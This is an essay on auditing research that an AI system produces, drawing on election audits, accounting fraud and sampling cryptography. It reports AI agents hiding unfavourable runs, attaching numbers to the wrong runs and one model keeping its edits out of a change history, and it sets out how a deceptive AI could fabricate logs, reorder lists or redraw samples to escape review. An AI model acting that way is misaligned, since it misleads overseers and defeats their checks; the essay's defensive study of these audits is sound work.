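Nearly everyone who heard that the printout was the official record glanced at it, but only 16% reported the error. People who also had a written list to compare with the printout did best. But there were only 21 of them, and the experimenters supplied the list, so some may have been checking that they had followed instructions. Bernhard and colleagues still tentatively recommend that voters bring their own lists. Of the 44 people who mentioned a discrepancy in the exit survey, five thought they might have made the mistake themselves.

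Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, measured separately whether voters check their printed ballots and whether those who check notice errors. Their 108 participants voted from a list, which they kept, and then received a printout with changed votes in either one contest or 40% of contests. Only 25 people examined the printout: 44% of those the experimenters had urged to check, and 2% of the rest. Of those 25, 19 noticed at least one change. Kortum and colleagues conclude that voters can detect errors but mostly don't try, which election officials could address with better instructions. However, the sample of 25 is small, and the result is compatible with a true detection rate between about 55% and 91%.

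In a later, larger test of ability, *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022) told 64 people in advance to look for differences between the printout and their votes. Across 1,440 contests, the participants made four errors, three of which were missed changes. The overall accuracy of 99.8% is inflated because most of the contests were unaltered. But if the experimental groups were equal in size, the printouts contained 224 altered contests, and participants caught 221 of them, or nearly 99%.

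They also took an average of 57 seconds for a ballot with five contests and 226 seconds for one with 40. Real voters spend much less. Appel and colleagues cite observations from a Tennessee polling place in 2018, where half the voters didn't look at their printouts and the others spent an average of four seconds on 18 or more choices. In Georgia, observers watched more than 4,000 voters on Election Day in 2020. According to a state-commissioned study that The Atlanta Journal-Constitution obtained, 49% looked at the printout for at least a second and 19% for more than five seconds. Chapman, Baumeister and colleagues likewise found no strong habit of checking in *How Voters Review and Verify Ballots*, a 2024 report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The 2022 result is therefore a poor guide to what voters do now, though it gives a good idea of what they could do if somebody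 got them to work like proofreaders.

Bernhard and colleagues also calculated how much checking would be enough. If voters correct a share d of the altered ballots, a hacker who needs to overcome a margin m must alter m / (2(1 − d)) of all ballots, and a share d of the voters whose ballots are altered will complain. With a 1% margin and 1,000 voters in a polling place, a correction rate of 20% produces an average of 1.25 complaints, which officials would probably ignore, while a rate of 80% produces 20. A hacker could reduce the number of complaints by targeting voters who seem unlikely to check, such as those who skip some contests.

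The hacker's job becomes much harder if few people use the devices. In Maryland, where most voters mark ballots by hand, 1.8% used them. To overcome a margin of 0.5%, a hacker would have to alter about 15% of the machine-printed ballots. If voters caught only 6.7% of those alterations, 1% of the devices' users would complain. If the share of voters who use the devices is smaller than half the margin, misprinting cannot change the outcome.

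### Logs and reports from a single system

The research report has the same weakness if the AI writes both the results table and the raw logs. If a reviewer draws 100 runs and all of them match, this shows only that the table agrees with the logs, which it would whether the AI ran the experiments or made them up.

More documents from the same AI don't solve the problem. The reviewer might also have configuration files, charts, a history of changes to the code and a long explanation of the method. A person forging all of these would need weeks and would probably leave contradictions, but an AI can generate a thousand matching logs with a short script. A contradiction among the documents is still strong evidence that something is wrong, but finding none is less reassuring the more capable the AI is.

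An AI may be able to influence change histories, which seem more reliable than reports because software normally compiles them automatically. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an incident in which an early version of the model kept its edits out of the change history. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether the producer could have influenced a record, even if another program was supposed to write it.

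Consistency checks remain useful against cruder problems, such as a write-up that overstates its results. If the underlying measurements are sound, a reviewer can easily catch the overstatement by comparing the text with them. Even an overstatement that comes from carelessness or habitual optimism would mislead a reviewer who had only the write-up.

An AI that decides to deceive would do better to falsify the measurements as well. The reviewer then needs evidence from a source other than the AI, just as the most successful voters in Ann Arbor had a list that the voting machine had not printed.

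### What accountants do about the client's own books

Financial auditors have always worked with records that their clients write, and a fraud at McKesson and Robbins, a large American drug company, changed how they treat those records. The company's president, who called himself F. Donald Coster, was a convicted swindler named Philip Musica. When the fraud came to light in 1938, investigators found that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets on the previous year's balance sheet did not exist. Roughly $10 million of this was inventory, including drugs supposedly held in Canadian warehouses, and $9 million was money that customers supposedly owed.

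The company's auditors, Price Waterhouse, had compared the books with invoices, orders and shipping papers. These agreed, because Musica and his brothers had forged them. At the time, few people expected auditors to visit a warehouse or write to a customer. In 1939 the American Institute of Accountants made both steps a normal part of an audit:

- **Confirmation.** The auditor writes to a sample of customers and asks what they owe. The replies must go straight to the auditor, since a client who handles the letters can forge the answers. Auditors ask banks about the client's accounts in the same way.
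- **Physical inspection.** The auditor attends the stocktaking, watches the count and repeats part of it.

Both procedures replace a document with something the client finds harder to fake, but both have weaknesses. The outsider who confirms a record has to be independent of the client. One of Musica's brothers, also using a false name, ran the agency that supposedly handled the company's foreign drug sales, so a letter to that agency might have received a reassuring reply. A customer who confirms a debt may also be unable to pay it. An auditor who counts crates may not know what is in them or who owns them.

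A reviewer of AI work can use the same two procedures: asking the company that rents out the computers how many jobs the AI ran, and repeating some of the experiments. The reviewer has two advantages over an election official. An operator can usually record everything an AI does, whereas the secret ballot forbids anyone to watch what a voter touches on the screen. If the reviewer discovers invented logs, someone can often run the experiments again, but election officials cannot recover votes lost to misprinted ballots.

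### Logs that the AI cannot alter

The operator can have the computing platform record the runs instead of the AI. For each run, the platform saves the exact code and data, the start and finish times and the raw output in storage that the AI has no permission to change. The reviewer can then use a simple program to compare all 1,000 lines of the results table with the platform's records, without sampling. If 30 of the runs never took place, all 30 will be missing from those records.

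This works only if the AI cannot access the recorder. An AI that administers the platform, or finds a security flaw in it, is in the same position as the corrupt official with custody of the ballots. The people who set up the recorder therefore need to restrict the AI's access before the work starts, and someone other than the AI needs to check that the restrictions held, which is the counterpart of a compliance audit.

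The platform can also make an accurate record of a fake experiment. If the AI submits a program that waits for an hour and then prints an invented score, the platform will record that the program ran for an hour and printed that score. To detect this, the reviewer has to read the program or look for signs of real work, such as heavy processor use. A cleverer program might do an hour of real training and still print an invented score. Work that the AI does on another computer will not appear in the record.

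Outside records are valuable even if they cover only part of the work. Bernhard and colleagues' point about Maryland applies here too. Suppose the platform reliably recorded 975 of the 1,000 runs, and the AI wrote its own logs for the other 25. Even if all 25 logs are false, they can't overturn a score of 530 to 470, because that would take 30 false logs. If the AI wrote its own logs for 200 runs, the reviewer should concentrate on those 200.

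### Receipts from third parties

An AI that runs experiments often deals with outside organisations. It may rent computing time, send questions to another company's model, download a dataset or pay people to answer a survey. Each of these organisations can issue a digitally signed receipt, which the AI cannot forge without the signing key. A detailed receipt might show what question the AI sent, when it sent it and what answer it received.

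Some experimental voting systems give voters a similar receipt. Appel and colleagues describe Scantegrity, which the city of Takoma Park, Maryland, used in 2009 and 2011. When a voter fills in an oval with a special pen, a two-letter code appears, which the voter can later use to check cryptographically that the system counted the vote. The receipt must not let voters prove how they voted, since that would make it possible to buy votes. Receipts for AI work don't need this protection, though they may need to hide trade secrets or personal data.

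Most everyday receipts contain much less. A bill for 1,000 hours of computing shows that somebody used the time, but an AI with a budget can buy real computing time and do nothing useful with it. Receipts are better at exposing discrepancies. If the bill covers only 600 hours and the report describes 1,000 one-hour runs, something is wrong. A bill for 1,500 hours might mean that the AI left unfavourable runs out of its list. The reviewer should get receipts directly from the organisations that issued them, just as accountants insist on receiving the bank's letter themselves. The reviewer must also consider whether the organisation has a reason to help the producer, as a cloud company might if it were auditing its own model.

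### Re-running a sample of the work

Repeating part of the work is the closest equivalent to opening crates in an inventory audit. The reviewer reruns the experiment from the same starting point and checks whether the result matches the log. This will probably expose a fabricated log, even one that agrees with all the other evidence.

Jin and colleagues designed their block-by-block check for a customer who pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on the customer's data. The company keeps the model secret and may want to cut corners. It might stop training early, start from a cheaper model or plant a back door. The audit, which they call AFTune, works as follows:

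1. Before any contract exists, the company publishes a hash of the base model. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone changes the data. The customer hashes the training data.
2. During training, the company saves the numbers that enter and leave each block, along with the model's parameters at the block's start and end. It sends the customer their hashes, which commit it to those numbers.
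3. When training is over, the customer chooses which blocks to recheck.
4. A trusted execution environment loads the saved numbers for each chosen block. This is a sealed part of a processor that the cloud company's own staff cannot tamper with, and it can prove to the customer which program it is running. It confirms that the numbers match the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results.

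The company computes its own hashes, but the scheme does not rely on the company to vouch for itself, because the numbers that leave one block are the numbers that enter the next. The chain begins with the published base model and the customer's own data and ends with the finished model. If the finished model is not what the agreed training would have produced, at least one block, wherever the company chooses to put it, must have an output that does not follow from its input.

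If the company falsifies 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer rechecks ten, the chance of catching it is about 65%. Jin and colleagues also calculated figures for particular kinds of cheating in training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,048 examples. The table gives results for blocks of four layers and eight training steps.

| What the company does | Blocks that the customer rechecks | Chance of detection |
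| --- | --- | --- |
| Skips half the training steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the training steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Replaces every layer of the model at one step | 20% | 87.3% |
| Poisons 10% of the training data | 20%, from anywhere | 35.9% |
| Poisons 10% of the training data | 10%, all from blocks that take in data | 97.8% |
| Alters 10% of the parameters at one step | 50% | 50.0% |

A company that cheats to save money has to skip a lot of work, so it leaves many false blocks and is easy to catch. A saboteur who alters a few parameters needs only one false block, so rechecking half the blocks gives only an even chance of finding it. Poisoned data is much easier to find if auditors know where to look, because it can enter only at the first layers. The training run has about 128 blocks, and only 16 take in data, so an auditor who rechecks 10% of all blocks can cover most of those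 16.

Checking a sample takes a moderate amount of time and storage, but a complete check is slow. With recording on, the training run takes 76 seconds and saves 146 gigabytes of numbers. Rechecking one block takes about 48 seconds, so rechecking all 128 would take over an hour and a half on one machine, although several machines could share the work. The method can also check whether a particular answer came from the promised model. For the two language models that Jin and colleagues tested, recording slowed each answer by 4% to 15%, and rechecking a block took 6 to 27 seconds.

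A reviewer could adapt this to the 1,000 research runs. Suppose each run saves its state at ten points, and the reviewer has enough computing time to repeat 100 full runs. The reviewer could instead repeat one randomly chosen tenth of every run. If the AI had invented the saved states of even one run from start to finish, any tenth of it would fail. If it had altered 30 runs, but only within a single tenth of each, the chance of missing all 30 would be 0.9^30, or about 4%, the same as when the reviewer repeats 100 runs in full. Checking part of every run is therefore just as likely to catch an AI that alters small parts of runs, and much more likely to catch one that invents whole runs. However, the AI must save and hand over far more data.

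Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees fail if someone breaks into the trusted hardware. Whatever the hardware, re-running confirms only that a given program turns a given input into a given output. If the scoring script contains a false line, the repeated run will reproduce the false score exactly. If the AI gave method B worse settings than method A, an accurate repetition will favour method A again. The reviewer has to judge the script and the design of the comparison separately.

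Some work can't be repeated. Survey respondents may have changed their minds, a website may have been updated, and a laboratory sample may have been used up. To check such work, the reviewer depends on records that someone other than the AI made at the time.

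## Missing, duplicated and miscounted items

Accurate records of the listed runs don't help if the AI leaves runs off the list. Suppose the AI compares two equally good training methods in 1,060 runs, and each method wins 530. It deletes 60 of method A's losses and reports that A won 530 to 470. All 1,000 listed runs took place and their logs are accurate, so a reviewer will find nothing wrong with them, whether they check a sample of 100 or all 1,000.

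A random sample supports conclusions only about the list it came from. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their sampling protocol, and note that election officials leave it to the compliance audit to check whether the list is complete. In an election, the list is the ballot manifest, and small errors in it can void the audit's guarantee.

### How a false manifest breaks an audit

In an example from Fuller and colleagues, one box holds 49 ballots, all for candidate W, and another holds 51, all for candidate L. The machines announce that W won, and an attacker alters the manifest to list 51 ballots in W's box and 49 in L's, an error of only about 4% for each box. In a polling audit, officials pick a box with probability proportional to its listed size and then draw a ballot from it. They will draw a vote for W 51% of the time, so W appears to lead by two points when L won by two.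 A larger sample makes the officials more confident in the wrong winner.

Real boxes are more mixed, so the same trick needs larger errors. But many places vote very differently from their state as a whole. In Connecticut's 2024 presidential race, 26% of batches had a margin 30% different from the statewide margin.

In a comparison audit, the attacker can leave ballots out instead. The manifest lists 47 ballots in L's box, and the machine's table contains accurate entries for those 47 and for W's 49. W appears to have won by 2.1%. Officials draw entries from the table and fetch the matching ballots, so they find no discrepancies and can never draw the four ballots that have no entry. This attack works even if every box is evenly mixed.

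Overstating the size of a box doesn't help an attacker in a comparison audit, because officials will look for ballots that aren't there and count each one as an error. It can help in a polling audit. Bernhard points out that staff who choose ballots by cutting a stack like a deck of cards may never notice that the stack is too small.

Officials can prevent these attacks by counting the ballots in every box by hand, without reading the votes. Fuller and colleagues estimate that this takes 3.1 seconds per ballot, including unpacking, or nearly 14,000 hours for the 16.1 million ballots that Californians cast in 2024. In large states with moderate margins, this counting takes up 95% to 99% of an audit's time.

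### Checking a detailed list against a rough one

Fuller and colleagues propose a cheaper method, and prove that it works in their auditor-adversary game, whose full rules are:

1. The adversary inspects the ballots, sorts them into batches and gives each ballot an identifier. It may leave some ballots blank or use an identifier more than once.
2. The adversary supplies a rough manifest, which stands for what officials learn by weighing or measuring stacks of ballots. Each size must be within a fixed percentage of the truth, but the adversary chooses the errors within that range.
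3. The adversary writes the machine's table, with an identifier and a vote in each entry. The entries can be false, but no identifier may appear in the table twice, since a computer can easily check for that.
4. The auditor may ask for an exact count of any batch and for random ballots from any batch.
5. The auditor either accepts the reported result or declares the audit inconclusive.

To draw fairly from the whole election in step 4, the auditor needs to know how large each batch is. The machine's table gives precise sizes that may be false, so the auditor first checks them against the rough manifest, which is trustworthy but imprecise. In the main version that Fuller and colleagues tested, each rough size is within 4.9% of the truth, and the auditor requires each machine size to be within 4.9% of the rough size. Every machine size that passes is therefore within 10% of the truth.

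The auditor then draws batches at random, with larger batches more likely to be drawn, and counts the ballots in each one exactly. If any count differs from the machine's by more than a small tolerance, the audit is inconclusive. If batches with wrong sizes make up 10% of the listed ballots, 30 draws would include none of them about 4% of the time. The auditor reduces the margin by the largest effect that any remaining errors could have, and uses the reduced margin for the rest of the audit.

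For a comparison audit in California with a 3% margin, this means counting about 21,000 ballots instead of 16 million. The auditor compares 836 ballots with their entries instead of 263, but the whole audit takes 32 hours of work, about 1/438 of the time needed with a full count. The time for a polling audit falls by a factor of 27. These figures come from a model with assumed handling times, so a real audit might save more or less.

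### Ballots that share a number

Many polling-place scanners drop ballots into a bin in random order to protect voters' privacy, so finding one particular ballot may mean searching a whole batch. Fuller and colleagues suggest that staff instead draw a physical ballot, read the number the scanner printed on it and look up its entry in the table. This avoids the search, but an attacker can exploit it by printing the same number on several ballots.

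Suppose ten people vote, four for W and six for L:

| Number | Physical ballots with that number | Machine's entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | One vote for W each | W |
| 5 | Three votes for L | L |
| 6, 7, 8 | One vote for L each | L |
| 9, 10 | None | W |

According to the table, W won by six votes to four. If staff draw physical ballots, every ballot will match its entry, even if they draw all ten. The three ballots numbered 5 share one entry, which leaves two entries free for votes that nobody cast. If staff draw entries instead, each draw has a 2 in 10 chance of landing on entries 9 or 10, which have no matching ballots.

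*Adaptive Risk-Limiting Comparison Audits* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2024) proves that duplicate ballot numbers do not raise the risk when auditors sample entries from the table. But auditors who sample entries cannot detect ballots that the table omits, so they need to know that the table is long enough. If they sample ballots instead, they cannot detect invented entries, so they need evidence that the numbers on the ballots are unique.

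Auditors get that evidence by checking whether any two of the ballots they have drawn share a number. This is the birthday problem, in which a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. An attacker does best to use each duplicated number twice, because three copies free two entries but create three matching pairs. Suppose an attacker overcomes a 1% margin among a million ballots by duplicating 5,000 numbers. This creates 5,000 matching pairs among about 500 billion. A sample of k ballots contains about k²/2 pairs, so auditors need roughly 24,500 ballots for a 95% chance of finding a match. With four million ballots and the same margin, they need about 49,000. At a given margin, the sample grows with the square root of the number of ballots, whereas in an ordinary comparison audit it doesn't grow.

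Fuller and colleagues' own figure for a million ballots is higher, about 31,000, partly because they split the risk limit between this test and the comparison of votes. A polling audit would need about 89,000. In California, however, the new method would need 120,000 ballots at the same margin, more than polling would.

### Treating a missing ballot as the worst possible error

Suppose officials draw ballot number 17,256, which the manifest lists as the 142nd ballot in its group, and find only 140 ballots there. Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, recommend pretending that the missing ballot exists and is as damaging as possible to the announced result. In a comparison audit, officials assume that the machine recorded a vote for a loser as a vote for the winner. In a polling audit, they assume that the missing ballot shows a vote for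 every losing candidate.

The rule also covers ballots that the manifest never listed, as long as officials have an upper limit on the number cast, which they can get by counting signatures in the poll books. If the manifest lists 22,371 ballots and voters cast at most 24,000, officials draw numbers from 1 to 24,000 and treat any number above 22,371 as a missing ballot. Bañuelos and Stark prove that this keeps the risk within its limit. An unlisted ballot could not have been worse for the announced winner than officials assume, so they don't need to know how many ballots are missing.

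A loose upper limit makes a correct result harder to confirm. In this example, 1,629 of the 24,000 numbers have no ballot, so 6.8% of draws count as two-vote errors. If the margin were below about 14%, the audit would probably end in a full count. In Fuller and colleagues' simulations, a version of this rule worked only when the surplus was less than about a fifth of the margin. If the manifest lists more ballots than voters could have cast, Bañuelos and Stark advise officials to look for ballot stuffing and offer no statistical remedy.

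If an item is drawn for an audit and can't be produced, it counts as a failure. *MERGE* (2024), a voting scheme for people who vote in person at remote locations, uses this rule for paper ballots that arrive late or get lost in the mail. Karamuk and colleagues apply the same principle to items that a data holder fails to reveal. A reviewer should also fail a drawn log that the AI claims to have lost. If the reviewer drew a replacement instead, an AI with 30 false logs could hide them all by claiming to have lost each one that was drawn.

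### Selective reporting by AI agents

Researchers have already seen AI agents hide unfavourable runs. In InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's gain. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents made many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Transcripts indicated that the agents were aware of the practice. Little of the improvement remained once the evaluators removed the selection that their rules did not allow.

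People may also ask an AI to be selective. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) is about an agent that helps staff run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. In some sessions, the agent recommended dropping days with unfavourable results. One user had asked whether any seven-day period showed a statistically significant effect.

Capable agents don't always report selectively. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in two research projects, based on a reading of all the code the agents committed and the raw record of their model calls. The agents tended to drop attractive claims in favour of negative results, although seven of 11 people surveyed had expected them to cherry-pick or search for a significant result. Two projects are too few to show how common selective reporting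 is.

Agents also attach real numbers to the wrong runs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 256 numerical claims in 18 papers by AI agents. About four in five of the numbers without proper support appeared in the agent's files but came from a different run, metric or experiment. An automatic check for whether a number appears anywhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misplaced numbers. Every line of the results table therefore needs to name one run, and a reviewer has to check that the number came from that run.

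### Splitting, merging and copying runs

An AI that writes its own list also decides what counts as one item. Suppose it has falsified 30 of 1,000 runs and combines them into three items of ten runs each. The list now has 973 items, and a random sample of 100 misses all three falsified items about 72% of the time, compared with 4% when each run was a separate item. The AI could instead split each of the 970 honest runs into ten items. A sample of 100 items would then miss all 30 falsified runs about 73% of the time.

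The reviewer can prevent both tricks by defining what counts as an item before the work starts. They can instead draw items in proportion to the computing time each one used, just as election officials draw large batches more often than small ones.

An AI might also enter one successful run under several numbers. A computer can compare all 1,000 logs, so the reviewer doesn't need to sample them. The program should look for matching measurements rather than identical files, in case the AI has changed a date or a filename. Sampling matters when identifying each item takes effort. Suppose an AI lists 1,000 interviews with different people, but 100 people appear twice under different names. A reviewer who picks 100 entries at random and phones them has about a 63% chance of reaching someone twice.

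### Outside counts of an AI's runs

The research on manifests is about paper ballots, so applying it to AI experiments is an inference. The closest equivalent to weighing the ballots would be a count from a system the AI does not control.

| Outside count | What it could limit | How an AI might get around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute bill | Total hours, and so the number of full-length runs | Stop losing runs early, or describe them as tests |
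| Job scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines | Number of jobs | Put several runs into one job |
| Access log for the test data | Number of times a program read the data to score a model | Copy the data and score models on the copy |
| Request log of an outside model provider | Number of questions sent to the model | Combine several questions in one request |

A compute bill alone is probably too rough to reveal deleted runs. The AI that deleted 60 losses needed only 6% more computing time than it reported, which it could easily explain as debugging. A bill is more likely to expose an AI that repeats the whole study until it gets a good score. If the methods are equally good, A wins at least 530 of 1,000 runs only about 3% of the time, so the AI would need about 32 complete studies on average to get that result.

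The reviewer could combine these counts the way Fuller and colleagues combine two manifests. The AI states how many runs each scheduled job contained. The reviewer compares the total with the bill, then samples jobs with probability proportional to their hours and counts the runs in each. If 100 sampled jobs all contain the stated number of runs, the reviewer can be about 95% confident that jobs with wrong counts used no more than 3% of the hours.

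The reviewer should also look for scheduled jobs that the report doesn't mention, because they may be discarded losses. Honest researchers discard runs too, for instance when a machine crashes. Instead of arguing about each exclusion, the reviewer can follow Bañuelos and Stark's reasoning and count every unreported run as a loss for method A. Each one reduces A's lead of 60, so the AI needs fewer false runs to reverse the result:

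| Unreported runs | A's lead if all were losses | False runs needed to erase it | Chance that a sample of 100 misses them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 4% |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 12% |
| 40 | 20 | 10 | 35% |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

If the chance is too high, the reviewer can examine the excluded runs and restore the ones the AI had good reason to discard.

None of these counts would reveal how many ways the AI analysed the same results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists many such choices, including which metric to report, how to combine runs and which outliers to remove. Trying another option may take seconds and add almost nothing to a bill. The team behind the A/B testing agent now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time periods and for exclusions that someone proposed after seeing the results. Researchers traditionally guard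 against such searches by preregistration, publishing the planned analysis in advance. But *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that preregistration offers little protection when a study uses an already released model, because researchers can run and revise the analysis as often as they like before registering it.

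## Committing to the work before the sample is drawn

A complete list of runs and accurate logs don't help a reviewer if someone can steer the sample towards the good runs. Election workers in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, steered a sample in a similar way during a recount of the 2004 presidential election.

Third-party candidates had requested the recount. As Fox News explains, Ohio law required each county to choose 3% of its ballots at random and count them both by hand and by machine. If the two counts agreed, machines could recount the rest. If they differed, the county had to test another random 3%, and if the counts differed again, it had to count every ballot by hand, about 600,000 in Cuyahoga's case.

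Before the public recount on December 16, workers counted ballots behind closed doors to find precincts where the hand and machine counts would agree. The prosecutor told jurors that they wanted to "spend a day rather than weeks or months" on the recount, according to Associated Press' *Prosecutor claims recount rigged in Cuyahoga County*. Staff then counted 34 of the county's 1,436 precincts in front of dozens of witnesses. The totals matched, and machines counted the rest. *Workers accused of fudging ’04 recount* reports that observers doubted the precincts had been chosen at random, and that a worker acknowledged the earlier count when the observers asked.

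A defense lawyer told The NewStandard that the county had run every recount this way since at least 1987. A jury convicted two of the workers in 2007. *Election workers sentenced in Ohio recount*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the judge sentenced them to 18 months in prison but let them stay free on bail while they appealed. The prosecutor did not claim that the workers had changed the outcome.

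Someone could defeat the test without altering a ballot. Even if the public hand count was perfectly accurate, it gave no evidence about the other 1,402 precincts.

### The order of the steps

The Cuyahoga workers looked at the ballots and then chose the sample. A cheat can also learn the sample and then choose the work. An AI that knew which 100 of its 1,000 runs a reviewer would check could carry out those 100 properly and invent the other 900. A reviewer can prevent both kinds of cheating by insisting on this order:

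1. The producer finishes the work, including the logs, the results table, the conclusion and the numbering of the runs.
2. The producer publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the work that makes later changes detectable.
3. Someone generates a seed, a random starting value, in a way that neither the producer nor the reviewer controls.
4. Anyone who wishes computes the sample from the seed, using a method that the reviewer published beforehand.

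The timetable in the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2023) follows the same order. Each county finishes counting by the tenth day after an election. Counties that can run a comparison audit verify that the number of vote records matches the manifest and that the records add up to the reported totals. They then send the state the vote records and the manifest, with a hash of each.

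On the thirteenth day, the Secretary of State holds a public meeting where people take turns rolling a ten-sided die. Each roll supplies one digit of the seed, which must have at least 20 digits. The office picks the rollers at random from members of the public who attend, and staff step in if nobody attends. It publishes the seed immediately and the list of selected ballots before midnight. The office has already published the risk limit and the contests it will audit, so officials can't choose an easier test after seeing the sample. Georgia holds a similar ceremony. *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election* (Homan, 2026) describes 20 participants rolling one digit each.

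A twenty-digit seed is enough to choose any number of ballots. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended* (Rivest, 2018) recommends SHA-256, a standard hash function. A computer hashes the seed followed by ",1", then the seed followed by ",2", and so on. Each hash is a number of up to 78 digits that looks random. In the paper's example, 24 dice produce the seed 107432020578817523419453, and the first two hashes end in 105 and 379. If an AI's runs were numbered from 000 to 999, a reviewer could select runs 105 and 379 from those endings. Anyone who knows the seed will get the same list, which nobody can work out without it.

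### A seed that the producer knows too early

The 4% chance that a sample of 100 misses all 30 false runs comes entirely from the random draw. If the AI knows the seed before it commits to the work, it knows which runs the reviewer will check, such as 105 and 379, and can put its false runs elsewhere. The chance of missing them all is then 100%, even if every run outside the sample is false.

A seed selects positions in a list, so an AI that can reorder the list after learning the seed can move its good runs into the selected positions without altering any log. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* warns about the same trick with paper ballots. It suggests that polling places that audit their own ballots might generate their own seeds after staff have stacked the ballots in a fixed order.

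Work that arrives in installments needs a new seed each time. Australian officials audit ballots in batches while scanning continues, so Blom, Stark and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count*, propose that for each batch officials share the digital votes with observers, generate a seed in public and only then pull the paper ballots. If a reviewer used one seed for ten installments of an AI's runs, the AI could calculate the later samples as soon as it saw the first.

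Blom and colleagues also want officials to publish in advance the sampling software and the method of choosing the seed. Otherwise, someone with 20 slightly different programs could run them all on the same fair dice rolls and use the one that gave the most convenient sample.

### How a hash commits the producer

The simplest way for the producer to commit to 1,000 logs is to give the reviewer a complete copy before the sample is drawn. If the files are too large to copy or the producer has to keep most of them private, the producer can publish a hash of each file instead. The reviewer later checks any file they receive against its hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match shows that the producer hasn't changed the file since publishing the hash.

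A plain hash can reveal the contents of a short entry. If the entry can only be "run 17: A won" or "run 17: B won", anyone can hash both and see which one matches. To prevent this, the producer adds a long random number, called a salt, to the entry before hashing it, and reveals the salt only when it reveals the entry.

A hash doesn't show that a log is true, since an AI can hash an invented log as easily as a real one. It also doesn't show when the AI made the hash. An AI could wait for the seed, rewrite its logs, hash the new versions and claim that the hashes are a week old. So someone the AI doesn't control has to receive the hashes before the seed exists.

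A lone reviewer can do this simply by saving the hashes and then rolling dice. But outsiders would have to trust that the reviewer didn't warn the AI or ignore an inconvenient roll. Colorado deals with this in its election audits by rolling the dice in public. For online audits, a randomness beacon can replace the dice.

### Randomness beacons

A beacon publishes new random values on a schedule. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one that, in Rivest's description, takes 512 random bits from physical sources every minute. Rivest suggests that auditors could use it instead of dice or combine the two. Anyone trying to learn the combined seed in advance would then have to predict both. If auditors use only the beacon, they have to trust NIST not to leak or alter a value.

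The League of Entropy, a group of organizations, avoids this by jointly running a beacon called drand. Each operator holds a share of a secret signing key. Every three seconds, the operators jointly sign the current round number, and a hash of the signature becomes the random value. Each round has only one valid signature, so the operators can't make several and publish the one they prefer. A minimum number of operators must take part to produce a signature. However, if that many conspired, they could calculate future values as far ahead as they liked.

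Some public sources of random numbers are unsuitable. Karamuk and colleagues reject the one built into the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, because the participants who contribute last in each period can bias the result.

### The NoCherry protocol

In November 2026, Karamuk and colleagues published a protocol called NoCherry that combines commitments with drand. They designed it for organizations that keep AI test questions secret but want to prove that a published sample of the questions is representative. It could also apply to the 1,000 runs:

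1. **Hash the items.** The producer hashes each run's files, adds a random 32-byte salt and hashes again. It puts the results in a list along with the share of items to be sampled and the current round number of the beacon, and signs the list.
2. **Register the list.** The producer sends the signed list to several servers that different organizations run. The servers never see the files.
3. **Check the time.** The sample will depend on the beacon value two rounds after the one in the list. Each server notes when the list arrived and rejects it unless that value is still more than a second away.
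4. **Draw the sample.** When the beacon publishes the value, a public formula combines it with a hash of the signed list and selects exactly 100 runs. Every server gets the same 100.
5. **Issue receipts.** Each server signs a receipt that contains the list, the time it arrived, the beacon value and the selection.
6. **Reveal the selected runs.** The producer hands over the files and salts for those 100 runs. Anyone can check them against the receipts, even if the servers have since shut down. If the producer doesn't reveal a selected run, that run fails.

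The audit would catch an AI that registered a hash without having a log if the beacon selected that run. The AI couldn't write the log afterwards, because it would have to find a file that produces the hash it had already published.

The round number in step 1 keeps servers from drawing different samples for the same list. If each server used the next beacon value, a list that reached two servers, one before and one after a new value came out, would get two different samples, and the producer could show whichever it preferred. Karamuk and colleagues tested this with three servers and deliberate delays of up to three seconds. Without the fixed round number, the servers used different rounds in 211 of 420 trials, and 208 of those produced different samples. With it, servers that accepted a list always used the same round. However, the producer has only two to five seconds to reach every server,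 and must sign a new list if it reaches none of them in time.

Committing to the work takes little computing time. A laptop can hash and salt 100,000 items in a fifth of a second, not counting the time to read large files, and can check a receipt even faster. However, Karamuk and colleagues ran all three servers on a local test system, and nobody had yet used the current version in production.

### Drawing repeatedly and keeping the best sample

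An unpredictable draw doesn't protect the reviewer if the AI can secretly repeat it. The AI could register the same 1,000 runs several times, changing the salts or the order each time. Each version has a different hash, so it gets its own random sample. The AI waits for the beacon, finds a version whose sample contains no bad runs, and shows the reviewer only that version's receipt.

If one sample has a chance P of including a bad item, then g samples all include one with probability P^g. The AI escapes if at least one sample is clean, which has probability 1 − P^g. With ten bad runs among 1,000 and a sample of 100, P is about 0.65, so the AI escapes with probability 0.35 after one draw and 0.88 after five. The table gives the results for other cases.

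| Hidden draws | Escape with 10 bad runs | Escape with 30 bad runs | Escape with 50 bad runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 57% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 88% | 19% | 2% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 56% | 9% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 98% | 36% |

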